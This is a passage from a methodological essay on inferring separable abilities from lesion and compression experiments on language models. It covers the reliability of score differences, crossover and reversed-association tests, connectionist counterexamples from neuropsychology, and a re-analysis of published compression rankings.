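Pairing helps less when both versions are damaged, because they agree only weakly on which questions they still answer correctly. If their results have a correlation of 0.25 and both score about 50%, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.1 points to 3.5. Pairing also can't be used between two tasks with different questions. If each task's loss has a standard error of 2.0 points, the difference between the losses has a standard error of 2.8, so the choice of questions could produce a gap of 5 points between the tasks.

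### How unusual a gap is depends on the correlation

Even a precisely measured gap between two tasks may be ordinary. In a hypothetical example from Bates and colleagues, Charlie has extreme scores on two measures, while Fred is fairly close to average on both. If the measures are unrelated, Charlie is the unusual one. If they correlate at 0.90, Fred is unusual because his scores don't go together as expected, while Charlie's do. A heavily damaged model that does badly on two related tasks is like Charlie, and a mildly damaged one with a modest gap between them may be like Fred.

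When two sets of scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at *r*, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*)). The table shows how common a gap of 1.2 would be if the scores were normally distributed.

| Correlation between the measures | Standard deviation of the gap | Subjects with a gap of 1.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 40% |
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 29% |
| 0.84 | 0.57 | 3% |

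The last two correlations come from patients whom Bates and colleagues studied in a Rome hospital. Scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84 in 157 patients, and scores for repeating and understanding sentences correlated at 0.35 in 130. If the two naming scores were independent, about 79 patients would have been above average on one and below average on the other. They found 20, and none who was a full standard deviation above average on one and a full standard deviation below on the other. Two tests of neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to notice one side of space, correlated at 0.60, and 39 of 146 patients dissociated, about twice the share for naming. Researchers had expected dissociations between nouns and verbs, but had little theoretical interest in one between two tests of the same disorder.

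Two tests of the same ability can correlate poorly if they are unreliable, so a low correlation does not prove that two abilities are separate. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their scores will correlate at only √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and about 30% of subjects will score above average on one test and below average on the other. If both reliabilities are 0.9, that share falls to about 14%.

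The gap between two good tests can itself be a poor measure. If both tests have equal variance and a reliability of 0.9, and they correlate at 0.84, the reliability of the difference between them is

(0.9 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.38.

Subtracting one test score from another removes most of what the tests have in common and leaves the errors. *Problems with individual difference measures based on some componential cognitive paradigms* (1989) warns that slopes and ratios can be as unreliable as differences, even when the scores behind them are reliable. This matters for damaged models, because fragility is a slope and a chance-corrected score is a ratio. Researchers should calculate the reliability of the number their claim depends on, for example by computing that number separately from two halves of the questions and comparing the results.

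To judge a gap between two tasks after a lesion, one needs to know how strongly their scores correlate across randomly damaged copies of the model. This correlation also depends on how much the damage varies among the copies. If it ranges from almost none to nearly total, any two tasks will correlate strongly, because heavier damage lowers both scores. If all the copies have lost about the same amount overall, the correlation will be much weaker, and a gap that looked unusual in the wider pool may be common. This is another reason to match the random control to the lesion's overall loss.

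The relation between the tasks may also be curved, because performance falls faster on a fragile task than on a robust one, but an ordinary correlation assumes a straight line. Bates and colleagues suggest straightening the relation with a transformation. If both tasks follow Wang and Bagci's formula, plotting −log *c* for one task against −log *c* for the other gives a straight line, except near the floor, where a few lucky answers can move a point a long way.

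## Testing for a crossover between two lesions

Matching two tasks is laborious and never quite complete, because the researcher can't see the performance/resource curves that matching is meant to equalize. With a second lesion, the researcher can compare the effects of both on each task rather than compare scores on two different tests. If one lesion leaves the model better at task I and the other leaves it better at task II, the lesions have crossed over, and a single shared resource can't explain the result.

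### Two patterns with one name

Davies, following Shallice, separates two patterns that are both called double dissociation. The weaker one compares tasks within each patient. Patient A does significantly better on task I than on task II, and patient B shows the reverse. The crossover compares patients within each task. Patient A does significantly better than patient B on task I and significantly worse on task II.

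A single resource can produce the weaker pattern. Of the two hypothetical patients from Bates and colleagues discussed earlier, one keeps 75% of a single capacity and the other keeps 30%. One task follows the straight-line curve described in the opening section, and the other follows the S-shaped curve. Bates and colleagues draw the curves without giving scores, so the numbers here are illustrative.

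| Patient | S-shaped task | Linear task | Better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 75% of capacity | 97% | 75% | S-shaped task |
| Keeps 30% of capacity | 10% | 30% | Linear task |

The first patient is better than the second on both tasks, as one would expect if the first had lost less of the same thing. Many researchers would still call this a double dissociation, because each patient does clearly better on a different one of the two tasks.

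A graph can hide this if the patients are on the horizontal axis. With one line for each task, the lines run from 97 to 10 and from 75 to 30, and they cross. With the tasks on the horizontal axis and one line for each patient, the lines never meet. Loftus counts an interaction as a crossover if the lines touch in either arrangement, which is reasonable when all the scores come from one test and lie on one scale. Two tasks with different curves don't share a scale, so only the graph with one line for each patient (or lesion) is informative.

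Neuropsychologists often also require that each patient's better score lie in the normal range, but this doesn't rule out a single resource. Suppose healthy people score at least 85 on both tasks. Patient A scores 96 on task I and 84 on task II, while patient B scores 60 and 86. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, with a large gap between the two scores. But the patients differ by only two points on task II, and their true scores on it may both be 85. A single resource would then explain the results if patient B has less of it and performance on task II stays the same over that range. The same problem can arise with two lesioned models when a researcher calls an ability spared because its score stayed within 5% of the baseline.

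### Why one resource can't produce a crossover

Suppose lesions A and B leave amounts *r*A and *r*B of the resource. Let *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) be the scores on tasks I and II when an amount *r* remains, and assume that neither score falls as *r* grows.

1. Suppose lesion A leaves the model better at task I, so *f*(*r*A) > *f*(*r*B).
2. Then *r*A must be greater than *r*B, because with an equal or smaller amount of the resource the score on task I could not be higher.
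3. Since *r*A is greater than *r*B, *g*(*r*A) is at least as high as *g*(*r*B). Lesion B therefore can't leave the model better at task II.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of either curve or on the lesions being equally severe. It uses only comparisons between lesions on the same task. Suppose lesion A leaves scores of 60 on task I and 80 on task II, and lesion B leaves 50 and 90. Both lesions leave the model better at task II, so the weaker pattern is absent, and Davies would not strictly call this a double dissociation with crossover, but the result still rules out an explanation based on a single resource.

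Each comparison is between two lesioned models on a single task, which removes most of the problems that the earlier checks were designed to catch. Both models answer the same questions, in the same format and with the same chance of guessing right. Correcting for chance, converting to log-odds or applying any other rescaling that preserves order can change the size of the gap between the models, but not which one scores higher. This holds even if each task is rescaled differently. So task II can be much harder than task I, or multiple choice where task I is free-form, and these differences alone will not create a crossover.

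Changing the marking rule can change which answers count as right, so it does more than rescale the scores. In Hu's tool-use study, a new rule reversed the ranking of the two versions of Llama. A crossover should therefore hold under every reasonable marking rule. A lesion may also damage the model's ability to follow a template, which would be a real second process but probably not the one the researcher was looking for. Using the same format for both tasks avoids most of this problem.

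Ceilings and floors can hide crossovers. On the logistic curve, a 23-point advantage for lesion B on questions of medium difficulty may shrink to little more than one point on easy ones. A researcher who used only the easy questions would see a tie on task II and miss the crossover.

### Running the test

The proof concerns true scores, but measured scores are noisy. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 12 points, as estimated earlier from Wang and Bagci's random damage, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points. Suppose two lesions truly do the same harm as each other on each task, and the noise on one task is independent of the noise on the other. A researcher who makes one damaged copy with each lesion will then find gaps of more than 10 points between the lesions, in opposite directions on the two tasks, about 15% of the time. This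 looks like a crossover, so the design has to make such false crossovers unlikely.

The researcher should state in advance which lesion is expected to spare which task, and should find the lesions with questions that the final test doesn't use. Otherwise the lesions may fit quirks of the test questions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives reason to worry about this. It searched for sets of attention heads whose removal gives a model's language the features of a target type of aphasia, such as Broca's or Wernicke's. Lesions found for the same target on two different language tasks shared heads, but a lesion found on one task rarely reached its target on the other.

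The two lesions should also be reasonably distinct. In one of the study's models, Pythia-6.9B, the lesion for Wernicke's aphasia was a single head, which was one of the 578 heads in the lesion for Broca's. When one lesion contains the other, a crossover could appear only if removing the other 577 heads made the model better at some task.

The test will often fail to find a crossover unless the two lesions do similar overall harm, though the proof doesn't require this. If lesion B does much more harm overall, the model may do better at both tasks under lesion A than under lesion B, even when the lesions damage different machinery. Reference tasks, chosen as for the random control, can show which doses of A and B do similar overall harm.

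A very light lesion leaves performance on both tasks near baseline, and a very heavy one destroys it. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* lesioned increasing shares of the units it had linked to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. In the model OLMo, scores for the two lesions on an aphasia test converged to similarly low levels as the lesions grew. Finding the range in which two lesions can differ in effect therefore requires testing several lesion sizes.

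But running five doses of each lesion gives 25 pairs of conditions to compare, and some pair may show a crossover by chance. It is safer to use the reference tasks to fix one pair of doses for the main test and keep the other pairs for the plot described below.

An aimed lesion may involve no random draw if the method ranks the units and removes the top 2%. Repeating the ranking with different samples of text or questions gives slightly different lesions of the same kind. If their scores vary as much as those of Wang and Bagci's random runs, the difference between the two lesions' average scores has a standard error of about 10 points with three runs of each lesion and about 5 points with ten. Aimed lesions may well vary less, but the researcher has to measure the variation.

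Both differences should be tested with paired comparisons, question by question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, offers McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Where questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a standard error that treats the groups, rather than single questions, as the independent units. A paired test on two damaged models only shows whether those two models differ. A claim about the two kinds of lesion also has to account for variation between runs.

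A crossover requires the two lesions to differ significantly on both tasks, in opposite directions. This requirement keeps false crossovers rare. In the worst case, a single resource makes the lesions differ greatly on task I and not at all on task II. The outcome then depends only on task II, where a two-sided test at the usual 5% level will find a significant difference in the opposite direction 2.5% of the time. But a researcher who tries twenty independent pairs of tasks like this would find at least one false crossover about 40% of the time.

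A claim about language models in general needs the crossover to appear again in a second model, preferably from another family. Repeating the test with a different benchmark for each ability is also useful, since the crossover may depend on something specific to one set of questions.

### One result that passes and one that fails

Suppose a researcher tests two lesions with ten runs per lesion and 400 questions per task. The intact model scores 85% on both tasks. Scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points for the difference between lesions. The choice of questions contributes a standard error of about 3 points, so the combined standard error is √(5.4² + 3²), or 6.2 points. The table shows two invented outcomes.

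| Outcome | Task | After lesion A | After lesion B | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | I | 68% | 51% | A ahead by 17 | 2.7 |
| Passes | II | 47% | 62% | B ahead by 15 | 2.4 |
| Fails | I | 72% | 49% | A ahead by 23 | 3.7 |
| Fails | II | 58% | 64% | B ahead by 6 | 1.0 |

Two lesions pass the test when the model does better on one task with the first lesion than with the second, the reverse holds on the other task, and both differences are larger than noise would easily produce. A single shared resource is then no longer a good explanation.

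The failing case would look just as persuasive in a bar chart. Lesion A leaves the model 14 points better at task I than at task II, and lesion B leaves it 15 points better at task II than at task I. But on task II, the model with lesion B scores only 6 points higher than the model with lesion A, a difference of one standard error. Lesion A may simply do less harm, with accuracy on task II flat at about 61% between the two levels of damage. The experiment therefore found no crossover, but this doesn't show that the tasks share a resource. If the 6-point difference is real, confirming it would take about 40 runs of each lesion and 1,600 questions. Finding harder or easier questions on which the lesions differ more would probably take less work.

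### Plotting one task against the other

A crossover test compares two lesions at only one pair of doses. To use all the data, a researcher can plot the score on task II against the score on task I, with one point for each combination of lesion and dose. Neither axis shows the remaining resource, which nobody can observe. Allen and Cocchini call the result a performance/performance curve because it combines two performance/resource curves.

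If both tasks depend on one resource and neither improves as it shrinks, all the points must lie on a single curve that never falls from left to right. In the worked example from the opening section, the curve is the fourth power of the robust score. Applying random damage at different doses is an easy way to trace the curve, and a lesion whose point lies well off it needs an explanation other than a single shared resource.

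The plot can reveal a second process when the lesions never cross at equal doses, as in these invented scores.

| Dose | Lesion A: task I, task II | Lesion B: task I, task II |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Light | 84%, 88% | 82%, 70% |
| Medium | 72%, 85% | 66%, 48% |
| Heavy | 60%, 81% | 45%, 25% |

At every dose, lesion A leaves the model better at both tasks, so a comparison row by row suggests only that lesion B is more severe. On the plot, the points for lesion A drift left with little loss on task II, while those for lesion B drop steeply. No single rising curve fits both sets. The light dose of lesion B and the heavy dose of lesion A make this plain, because lesion B is 22 points ahead on task I and lesion A is 11 points ahead on task II. The crossover was there all along, but between unequal doses. (A researcher who finds such a pair by looking at the plot should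 test it again on new runs.)

*Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) introduced a more general version of this test, called reversed association. It requires the scores on the two tasks to move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. The proof above assumed that both tasks get worse, or at least no better, as the resource shrinks. Reversed association assumes only that each score consistently rises or consistently falls with the underlying process. If one score rose with the process and the other fell, a single process could produce a crossover, but then the two scores would always move in opposite directions.

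In a lesion experiment, the intact model usually serves as the missing condition. Both scores fall from the intact model to lesion A, and then one rises and the other falls between lesions A and B. Showing this pattern requires four significant differences: the intact model scores higher than lesion A on both tasks, lesion A scores higher than lesion B on task I, and lesion B scores higher than lesion A on task II. Kadlec and van Rooij point out in *Beyond Existence* that the crossover alone is enough if one assumes that every score rises with the process behind it.

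Reversed association can appear even with one kind of damage. Suppose that as pruning increases, a model's fact recall goes from 80% to 70% to 40%, while its accuracy on questions whose prompt contradicts the facts goes from 50% to 60% to 30%. The scores first move in opposite directions and then fall together. Cheng and colleagues may have found a real case in Pythia models, where pruning sometimes improved question answering but not mathematics or code.

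A reversed association shows that more than one process is involved, but not that the processes can vary independently. Dunn and Kirsner thought it showed both. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one task depends on the sum of two processes, *p* and −*p*², so the first process completely determines the second. The task's score rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. If another task's score only rises with *p*, the two scores show a reversed association. The pruned model might be similar, if its memory for facts and its use of the prompt both depend on how many weights remain.

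### Why one score is not enough

Crossing a lesion with some other change can produce a crossover in a single score. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, argues that such a crossover is weak evidence about the number of processes, even though no rescaling can remove it. A single process may respond most strongly to an intermediate input, so two changes that each push the input away from that level can cancel out.

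Suppose a model answers questions best when the weight on its prompt, relative to its memory, is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Pruning raises the weight by 2, and an instruction to answer from memory lowers it by 2.

| Condition | Weight on the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, plain instruction | 5 | 80% |
| Pruned, plain instruction | 7 | 60% |
| Intact, told to use memory | 3 | 60% |
| Pruned, told to use memory | 5 | 80% |

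Pruning lowers the score by 20 points under one instruction and raises it by 20 under the other. This is a perfect crossover, but both changes depend on the same quantity.

If two tasks depend on a single process, both scores in each condition reflect the same output of that process, however the conditions affect it. If each score only rises or only falls with that output, the two scores must rank the conditions in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. Rankings that agree for some pairs of conditions and reverse for others count against a single process. So an experiment that reports only an overall score for each lesion can show which lesion does more harm, but can't test whether they harm different things.

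Requiring two measures is a demanding standard, and Henson notes that few brain-imaging studies have produced a clear reversed association. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this standard to published experiments cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning or two systems for learning categories. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, the believability of the conclusion mattered more and the logic mattered less, which the original researchers took as a sign of separate fast and slow processes. When Stephens and colleagues plotted the judgments made under pressure against those made without it, the four points fell very close to a single rising curve.

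They tested each dataset by finding the closest set of points that ordered the conditions the same way on both measures. They then simulated how often a single underlying variable would produce data that fitted as badly as the real data. Only 10 of 63 datasets on category learning required more than one variable. In 13 of the datasets, a factor supposedly affected the two kinds of learning in different ways, often opposite ones, but only one of these required more than one variable. In that experiment, pressure to perform well helped people learn one kind of category and hindered them with the other.

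For reasoning, the result depended on how much people's scores varied, which most of the papers had not reported. When the missing standard deviations were assumed to be 0.10, an optimistic value, 6 of 16 tests required more than one variable, but none did at 0.20 or 0.30. Whether the same data support a second process can therefore depend on the noise, so studies of damaged models should publish the scores of every run and not only the averages.

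As with the single-dial formula, a good fit to one curve doesn't prove there is only one process. Stephens and colleagues also warn that some of the experiments had too few conditions to detect a departure from the curve. Lesion studies can test more conditions, because adding another dose or lesion takes much less work than recruiting another group of people.

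## Explanations a crossover leaves open

A reliable crossover between two lesions rules out the explanation that both tasks draw on a single resource, the lesions remove different amounts of it, and neither score improves as it shrinks. Davies describes the boldest conclusion a researcher could then draw, that each task has a completely separate system. A more cautious conclusion is that the systems overlap but each task has some part to itself. However, two lesions can also produce a crossover when neither task has any part of its own.

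### Two components that both tasks use

Suppose a model has two components, and both fact recall and arithmetic need both of them. Recall is four times as sensitive to damage in component 1 as in component 2, and arithmetic is the reverse. With scores that fall as in the opening section's worked example, and with *a* and *b* for the damage to components 1 and 2,

recall = exp(−(4*a* + *b*)) and arithmetic = exp(−(*a* + 4*b*)).

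| Lesion | Recall | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage to component 1 (*a* = 0.2) | 45% | 82% |
| Light damage to component 2 (*b* = 0.2) | 82% | 45% |
| Heavy damage to component 1 (*a* = 1) | 2% | 37% |
| Heavy damage to component 2 (*b* = 1) | 37% | 2% |

The light lesions produce a perfect crossover, even though neither component is specific to recall or to arithmetic. The only hint of this comes from the heavy lesions, where damage to component 1 eventually removes most of the model's arithmetic ability too.

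Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) compares throwing the javelin with putting the shot. Both use the whole arm, but they press on different parts of the hand. An athlete with blisters from the javelin may still put the shot fairly well, and one with blisters from the shot may still throw the javelin. An observer who couldn't see the athletes' bodies might conclude that the two events used different limbs.

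Two tasks can share nearly all their machinery even when the crossover is extreme. In one of Chater's examples, one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the opposite allergy. Both foods pass through the same digestive system and differ only in some chemical details. Something does differ between the two, but it would be misleading to say that people have separate systems for prawns and peanuts.

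Fallback strategies are another source of crossovers. In Chater's example, healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. A language model might have similar fallbacks. If it lost its memory of capital cities, it could still name each country's largest city and often be right, but no such guess would help it name the author of a novel.

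A researcher may also infer the wrong parts from a crossover. Chater and Ganis took a circuit of seven logic gates that stores a single letter. In one setting it repeats each letter it receives, and in the other it keeps producing a letter it received earlier. They damaged the circuit in 30 ways. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only the ability to hold a letter, and sixteen abolished both. Some gates control whether a new letter gets in and others hold the current one. Both tasks depend on both groups, even though the lesion results suggest a separate module for each task.

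### A space without parts

Davies reports Shallice's example of two patients who are blind in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. This is a clean crossover, but the cells that serve the two positions do the same job, and no boundary separates them.

A language model might represent some things, such as years, on a continuous scale. Suppose it had units that each responded to a few neighbouring decades. One lesion could then impair answers to questions about the 1750s and spare those about the 1950s, and another could do the reverse. A researcher who tested only those two periods might wrongly report separate modules for eighteenth-century and twentieth-century history.

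### Networks that nobody divided into modules

Connectionist psychologists model the mind with small neural networks, which they can lesion as often as they like. Several asked whether a network trained as a single system would show double dissociations.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units (the units between input and output) to copy 224 of the 256 eight-bit strings exactly and to copy the other 32 with the last three bits flipped. The table gives the error rates after some of the most selective lesions they found.

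| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all the weights together | 0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0% |

Removing one connection or another was thus enough to produce a crossover. Shrinking all the weights, which is closer to untargeted damage, never produced one and generally destroyed the exceptions while sparing the rule.

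Some of the dissociations were artifacts of the statistical test. Among 10,000 cases with completely random weights, which should do equally badly on the rule and the exceptions, 806 showed a difference that should occur by chance only 1% of the time. This probably happened because the test treated errors as independent, although one weight affects many strings at once. With a different rule, such differences were rarer than chance would predict, so how often dissociations appear depends heavily on the task.

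Bullinaria and Chater suspected that the crossovers came from the small size of the networks, and later simulations supported this. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), reports that as the networks grew, the apparent double dissociations always became single ones, with regular items outlasting irregular ones. In a small network, one connection can contribute more to an output than the total from all the connections, because the others partly cancel its contribution. Removing that connection changes the answer abruptly. This was common with 30 hidden units and rare with 100. Avoiding the problem took tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units the task required.

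Language models are much larger, which should make such accidents rarer under random damage. Size alone does not guarantee this, since one lesion in the aphasia study described earlier required only a single attention head in a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Large networks may also have separate parts even if double dissociations fade. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 that serve both. If an experimenter removes 20 units at random, the chance of missing the division units entirely is about 3 in 1,000, so random damage would almost never reveal the two modules.

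Somewhat larger networks still produced the pattern occasionally. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses. They made 1,065 damaged copies, each missing a different random 3% of its connections. The scores for each kind of word formed a rough bell curve, and the scores for different kinds were only partly correlated. Some copies were therefore good at irregular nouns and bad at regular verbs, while others were the reverse. The single-resource proof doesn't apply here because each lesion removed a different set of connections, though always the same number.

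Davies describes a larger version by Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), with 13,720 copies that each lost a random 1% of their connections. They called a score intact if it was at least 95% of baseline and impaired if it was at most 50%. In 126 copies, regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired, while one copy showed the reverse. Running each lesion many times, as recommended in the previous section, would average out such rare cases.

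Lesions in different places can produce a much more systematic crossover. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, examined a network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. One set of connections approximates a word's meaning, and a second set, the clean-up connections, refines it. Removing 20% of the first set mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more. The network had no separate store for either kind of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up connections. The crossover therefore came from damage to two components that both tasks use. The example is small, with 40 words and only 10 clean-up units for meaning, and random damage to either set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit.

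Bullinaria also obtained a crossover from a network with 100 hidden units and no such division of labour. He trained it on regular and irregular patterns, showing it the irregular ones about 30 times as often to roughly make up for their irregularity. At carefully chosen levels of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections had opposite effects on the two kinds of pattern. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, report something similar in a network that forms past tenses. Deleting connections mainly harmed irregular verbs, while impairing its perception of the regular ending mainly harmed regular ones.

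In these last two cases the lesions were of different kinds. Comparing a pruned model with a quantized one is likely to raise the same problem, since a crossover may show only that pruning and rounding do different things to the same weights. It is better to apply one operation to two sets of components. Bullinaria and Chater also found that retraining after the damage could create, destroy or reverse dissociations in small networks, and that it removed them altogether in networks with spare capacity.

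### Lesions found by searching

Rare cases like Juola and Plunkett's are a concern in language model research because experimenters can search for them. Suppose a researcher ablates 10,000 units one at a time and tests the model on 300 questions from each of two tasks. Suppose also that no unit has any real effect on either ability, but each ablation still changes about 12 answers per task, half for the better and half for the worse. The change in each task's score then has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the gap between the two changes has a standard error of 1.6 points. The largest of 10,000 independent gaps will be about 3.9 times that, or 6 points.

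The researcher keeps the unit whose ablation seems to help task I most relative to task II, and the unit whose ablation seems to do the reverse. Ablating the first appears to raise task I by 3 points and lower task II by 3, and ablating the second appears to do the opposite. The two ablations differ by 6 points on each task, in opposite directions, and each difference is nearly four standard errors. The expected difference on fresh questions is zero, even though these results look like an excellent crossover.

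Fresh questions are therefore essential. Juola and Plunkett remark that damage will sometimes separate even arbitrary groups, such as words with even parity. As a second control, a researcher can split one task at random into two halves and rerun the whole search for units that separate them. Any crossover on the search questions measures the selection effect. If a crossover also appears on the questions held back for testing, the search and test questions have probably not been kept apart.

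### Damage that raises a score

In Juola and Plunkett's experiment, some damaged copies did better than the intact network on one kind of word. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so a copy that got 21 right scored 105% of baseline. Juola and Plunkett suggest that damage can remove something that was causing errors. Pruned language models have also improved on some tasks, including Jin and colleagues' tests with prompts that contradict a stored fact.

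The single-resource proof assumes that a resource that helps on one task doesn't hinder on another. Pruning could violate this assumption by weakening a model's memory, which helps the model recall facts but hinders it when the prompt contradicts them.

| Model | Fact recall | Questions with a contradicting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 50% |
| Light pruning | 74% | 55% |
| Heavy pruning | 60% | 62% |

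The lightly pruned model is better at recall, and the heavily pruned model is better at following the prompt. This is a crossover, even though the two conditions differ only in how much was pruned. A score above the baseline is therefore a reason not to rely on the crossover alone as evidence that the abilities are separable.

A crossover can also come from changing a single number, and the scores after damage may not reveal this. Davies describes a simulation by Kello and colleagues in which a network learned with a gain of 1, and then only the gain, which multiplies the input to the hidden units, was varied. At low gain the network did better on new words than on exceptions to the rules, and at high gain it did better on exceptions. Both scores probably fell at either extreme. If so, each peaked somewhere in the middle, and the results could even show a reversed association. Plotting scores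 against dose would help only if the experimenter varied the gain in both directions.

### What the sceptics and their critics dispute

Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable way to discover the structure of the mind. Juola and Plunkett agree, because we should expect rare patterns when damage has unpredictable effects. They compare the published cases to the few patients in an emergency ward who would interest a neurologist. Dunn and Kirsner showed in 1988 that two tasks can doubly dissociate without a module dedicated to either.

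Davies replies that the sceptics are attacking a rule the field never relied on. The titles of their papers suggest the target. Besides Juola and Plunkett's, they include Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003) and Van Orden, Pennington and Stone's *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001). Davies points out that nobody writes a paper called "Reaction times don't mean much". He and Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the method, think researchers infer separate modules as the best available explanation, not the only possible one.

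The history is less clear than Davies suggests. Teuber called the pattern "what is needed for conclusive proof", and Bullinaria and Chater quote a 1976 paper's claim that double dissociations should at the very least yield "a taxonomy of functional subsystems". Shallice himself complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat the inference almost as a matter of logic. So some people did hold the view that the sceptics criticised, even if careful practitioners never did.

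The two sides hardly differ on the logic, though. Bullinaria and Chater had already written in 1993 that a double dissociation is on a par with any other evidence. Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model can't reproduce it, and Davies accepts that networks without modules can produce double dissociations.

Researchers disagree about how much a double dissociation should change anyone's mind. Davies measures this by asking how much more probable the result is if the tasks have separate systems than if they share one. From Plunkett and Bandelow's counts, he puts the probability under one shared system at about 1.3 in a million, which is the chance that two damaged copies of the network drawn at random will show opposite patterns. But someone who searches all 13,720 copies is certain to find such a pair, because there are 126 of them.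 The low figure therefore suits a prediction made in advance. The sceptics' emergency ward analogy better describes a literature built from remarkable cases. Davies's comparison also needs the probability under separate systems, which is missing. To estimate it, he suggests damaging a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs in the same way and counting how often the pattern appears.

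Part of the dispute is about words. Chater would say that two tasks that share everything except two tiny components use the same system, while Davies would call those components separate modules. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word "module" altogether. For a language model, it is more useful to report which components a lesion damaged and how much performance on each task fell.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

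Damaging a component by increasing amounts can show whether it serves only one task or serves both unequally. In the recall and arithmetic example, arithmetic fell to 82% after light damage to component 1 and to 37% after heavy damage. If component 1 served only recall, arithmetic would stay at its baseline however heavy the damage. The researcher should therefore increase the damage until the component is gone, using questions hard enough to avoid a ceiling effect. A fallback strategy could still keep arithmetic accuracy high, so it is worth checking whether the damage changes the kinds of errors the model makes.

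A researcher could test for a boundary between two parts of a model by ablating a block of layers and shifting the block one layer at a time. If the parts are distinct, the pattern of losses should change abruptly as the block passes from one to the other. The visual field, by contrast, is continuous, so damage centred at 12 degrees would presumably impair vision somewhat at both 9 and 15.

Lesion location also adds weight to an observed crossover. Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two places. If one system does both tasks, he supposes that two patients will doubly dissociate with a probability of 0.001, wherever their lesions are. If there are two systems, he treats two arrangements as equally likely. If both systems are spread over the whole brain, the probability is still 0.001. If each system has its own place, the probability is 0.1 when the lesions are in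 different places and 0 when they are in the same place.

| What the researcher knows | One system | Two systems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scores | 0.001 | 0.0255 | 25.5 |
| The scores, and that the lesions are in different places | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 50.5 |

With these invented numbers, knowing the locations doubles the support for two systems, but only if both patients' brains have the same layout. Copies of one trained model share a layout, so the assumption is safe for them but not for two models trained separately. Coltheart doubts that evidence about brain activity can distinguish between theories of the mind, because such theories don't specify where anything happens. Davies answers that they don't specify the effects of brain damage either, so the study of patients already depends on assumptions linking mind and brain.

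New tasks can further test rival explanations of a crossover if those explanations predict different results. The original crossover in Plaut's network could arise because the network has separate stores for concrete and abstract words, or because words with more features of meaning rely more on the clean-up connections. If the second explanation is right, an abstract word with unusually many features should be among the first to fail when those connections are damaged.

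## Which compression results survive the checks

Most compression studies apply one method at increasing strength and report which ability declines first. Because such a study uses only one method, it can show at most a single dissociation, but the other checks still apply to its ranking of abilities. Many published rankings weaken once the scores are put on a common scale.

### A re-analysis of 20 studies

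Wang and Bagci examined 20 studies of how models lose abilities and recomputed the ranking of tasks where the published numbers allowed it. Of the 13 rankings they report, nine shrank, vanished or reversed after correction for chance or comparison within one format, and two held. Their study-by-study list seems to contain only 12 testable rankings, of which nine weaken, two hold and one is mixed. Seven of the 12 concern compression, and five of those seven weaken. The other five concern harm such as flipped bits or training on low-quality text.

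Du and colleagues (2025) found that a longer prompt lowered Mistral-7B's score by 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that models solve in writing, and by 20.3 points on MMLU. After correction for chance, the loss was larger on MMLU, at 70% compared with 48% on GSM8K. These figures imply that the model started about 71 points above chance on GSM8K and only 29 points above it on MMLU.

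For their re-analysis, Wang and Bagci read the relevant pages of each paper by eye, and they estimate an error of one to two points, and at most three, in values taken from charts. The results support their own theory about answer formats, so an independent repeat would be worth having. The figures below for Men, Li, Marchisio, Gromov and Liu are all Wang and Bagci's readings.

### Four rankings that weaken

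Men and colleagues (2024) removed whole layers from models and found that the ability to write summaries collapsed in the 7-billion-parameter versions. But in the 13-billion versions, performance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, fell more than summarization once BoolQ was corrected for chance (55 to 61% against 25 to 39%).

Results on the multiple-choice tests also differed from one another. In Llama-2-7B, the corrected changes ranged from a 14% gain on BoolQ to a 62% loss on CHID, a test of Chinese idioms. Wang and Bagci used a preprint of this study and note that the published version reports different summarization results, so the reversal may not apply to the published version.

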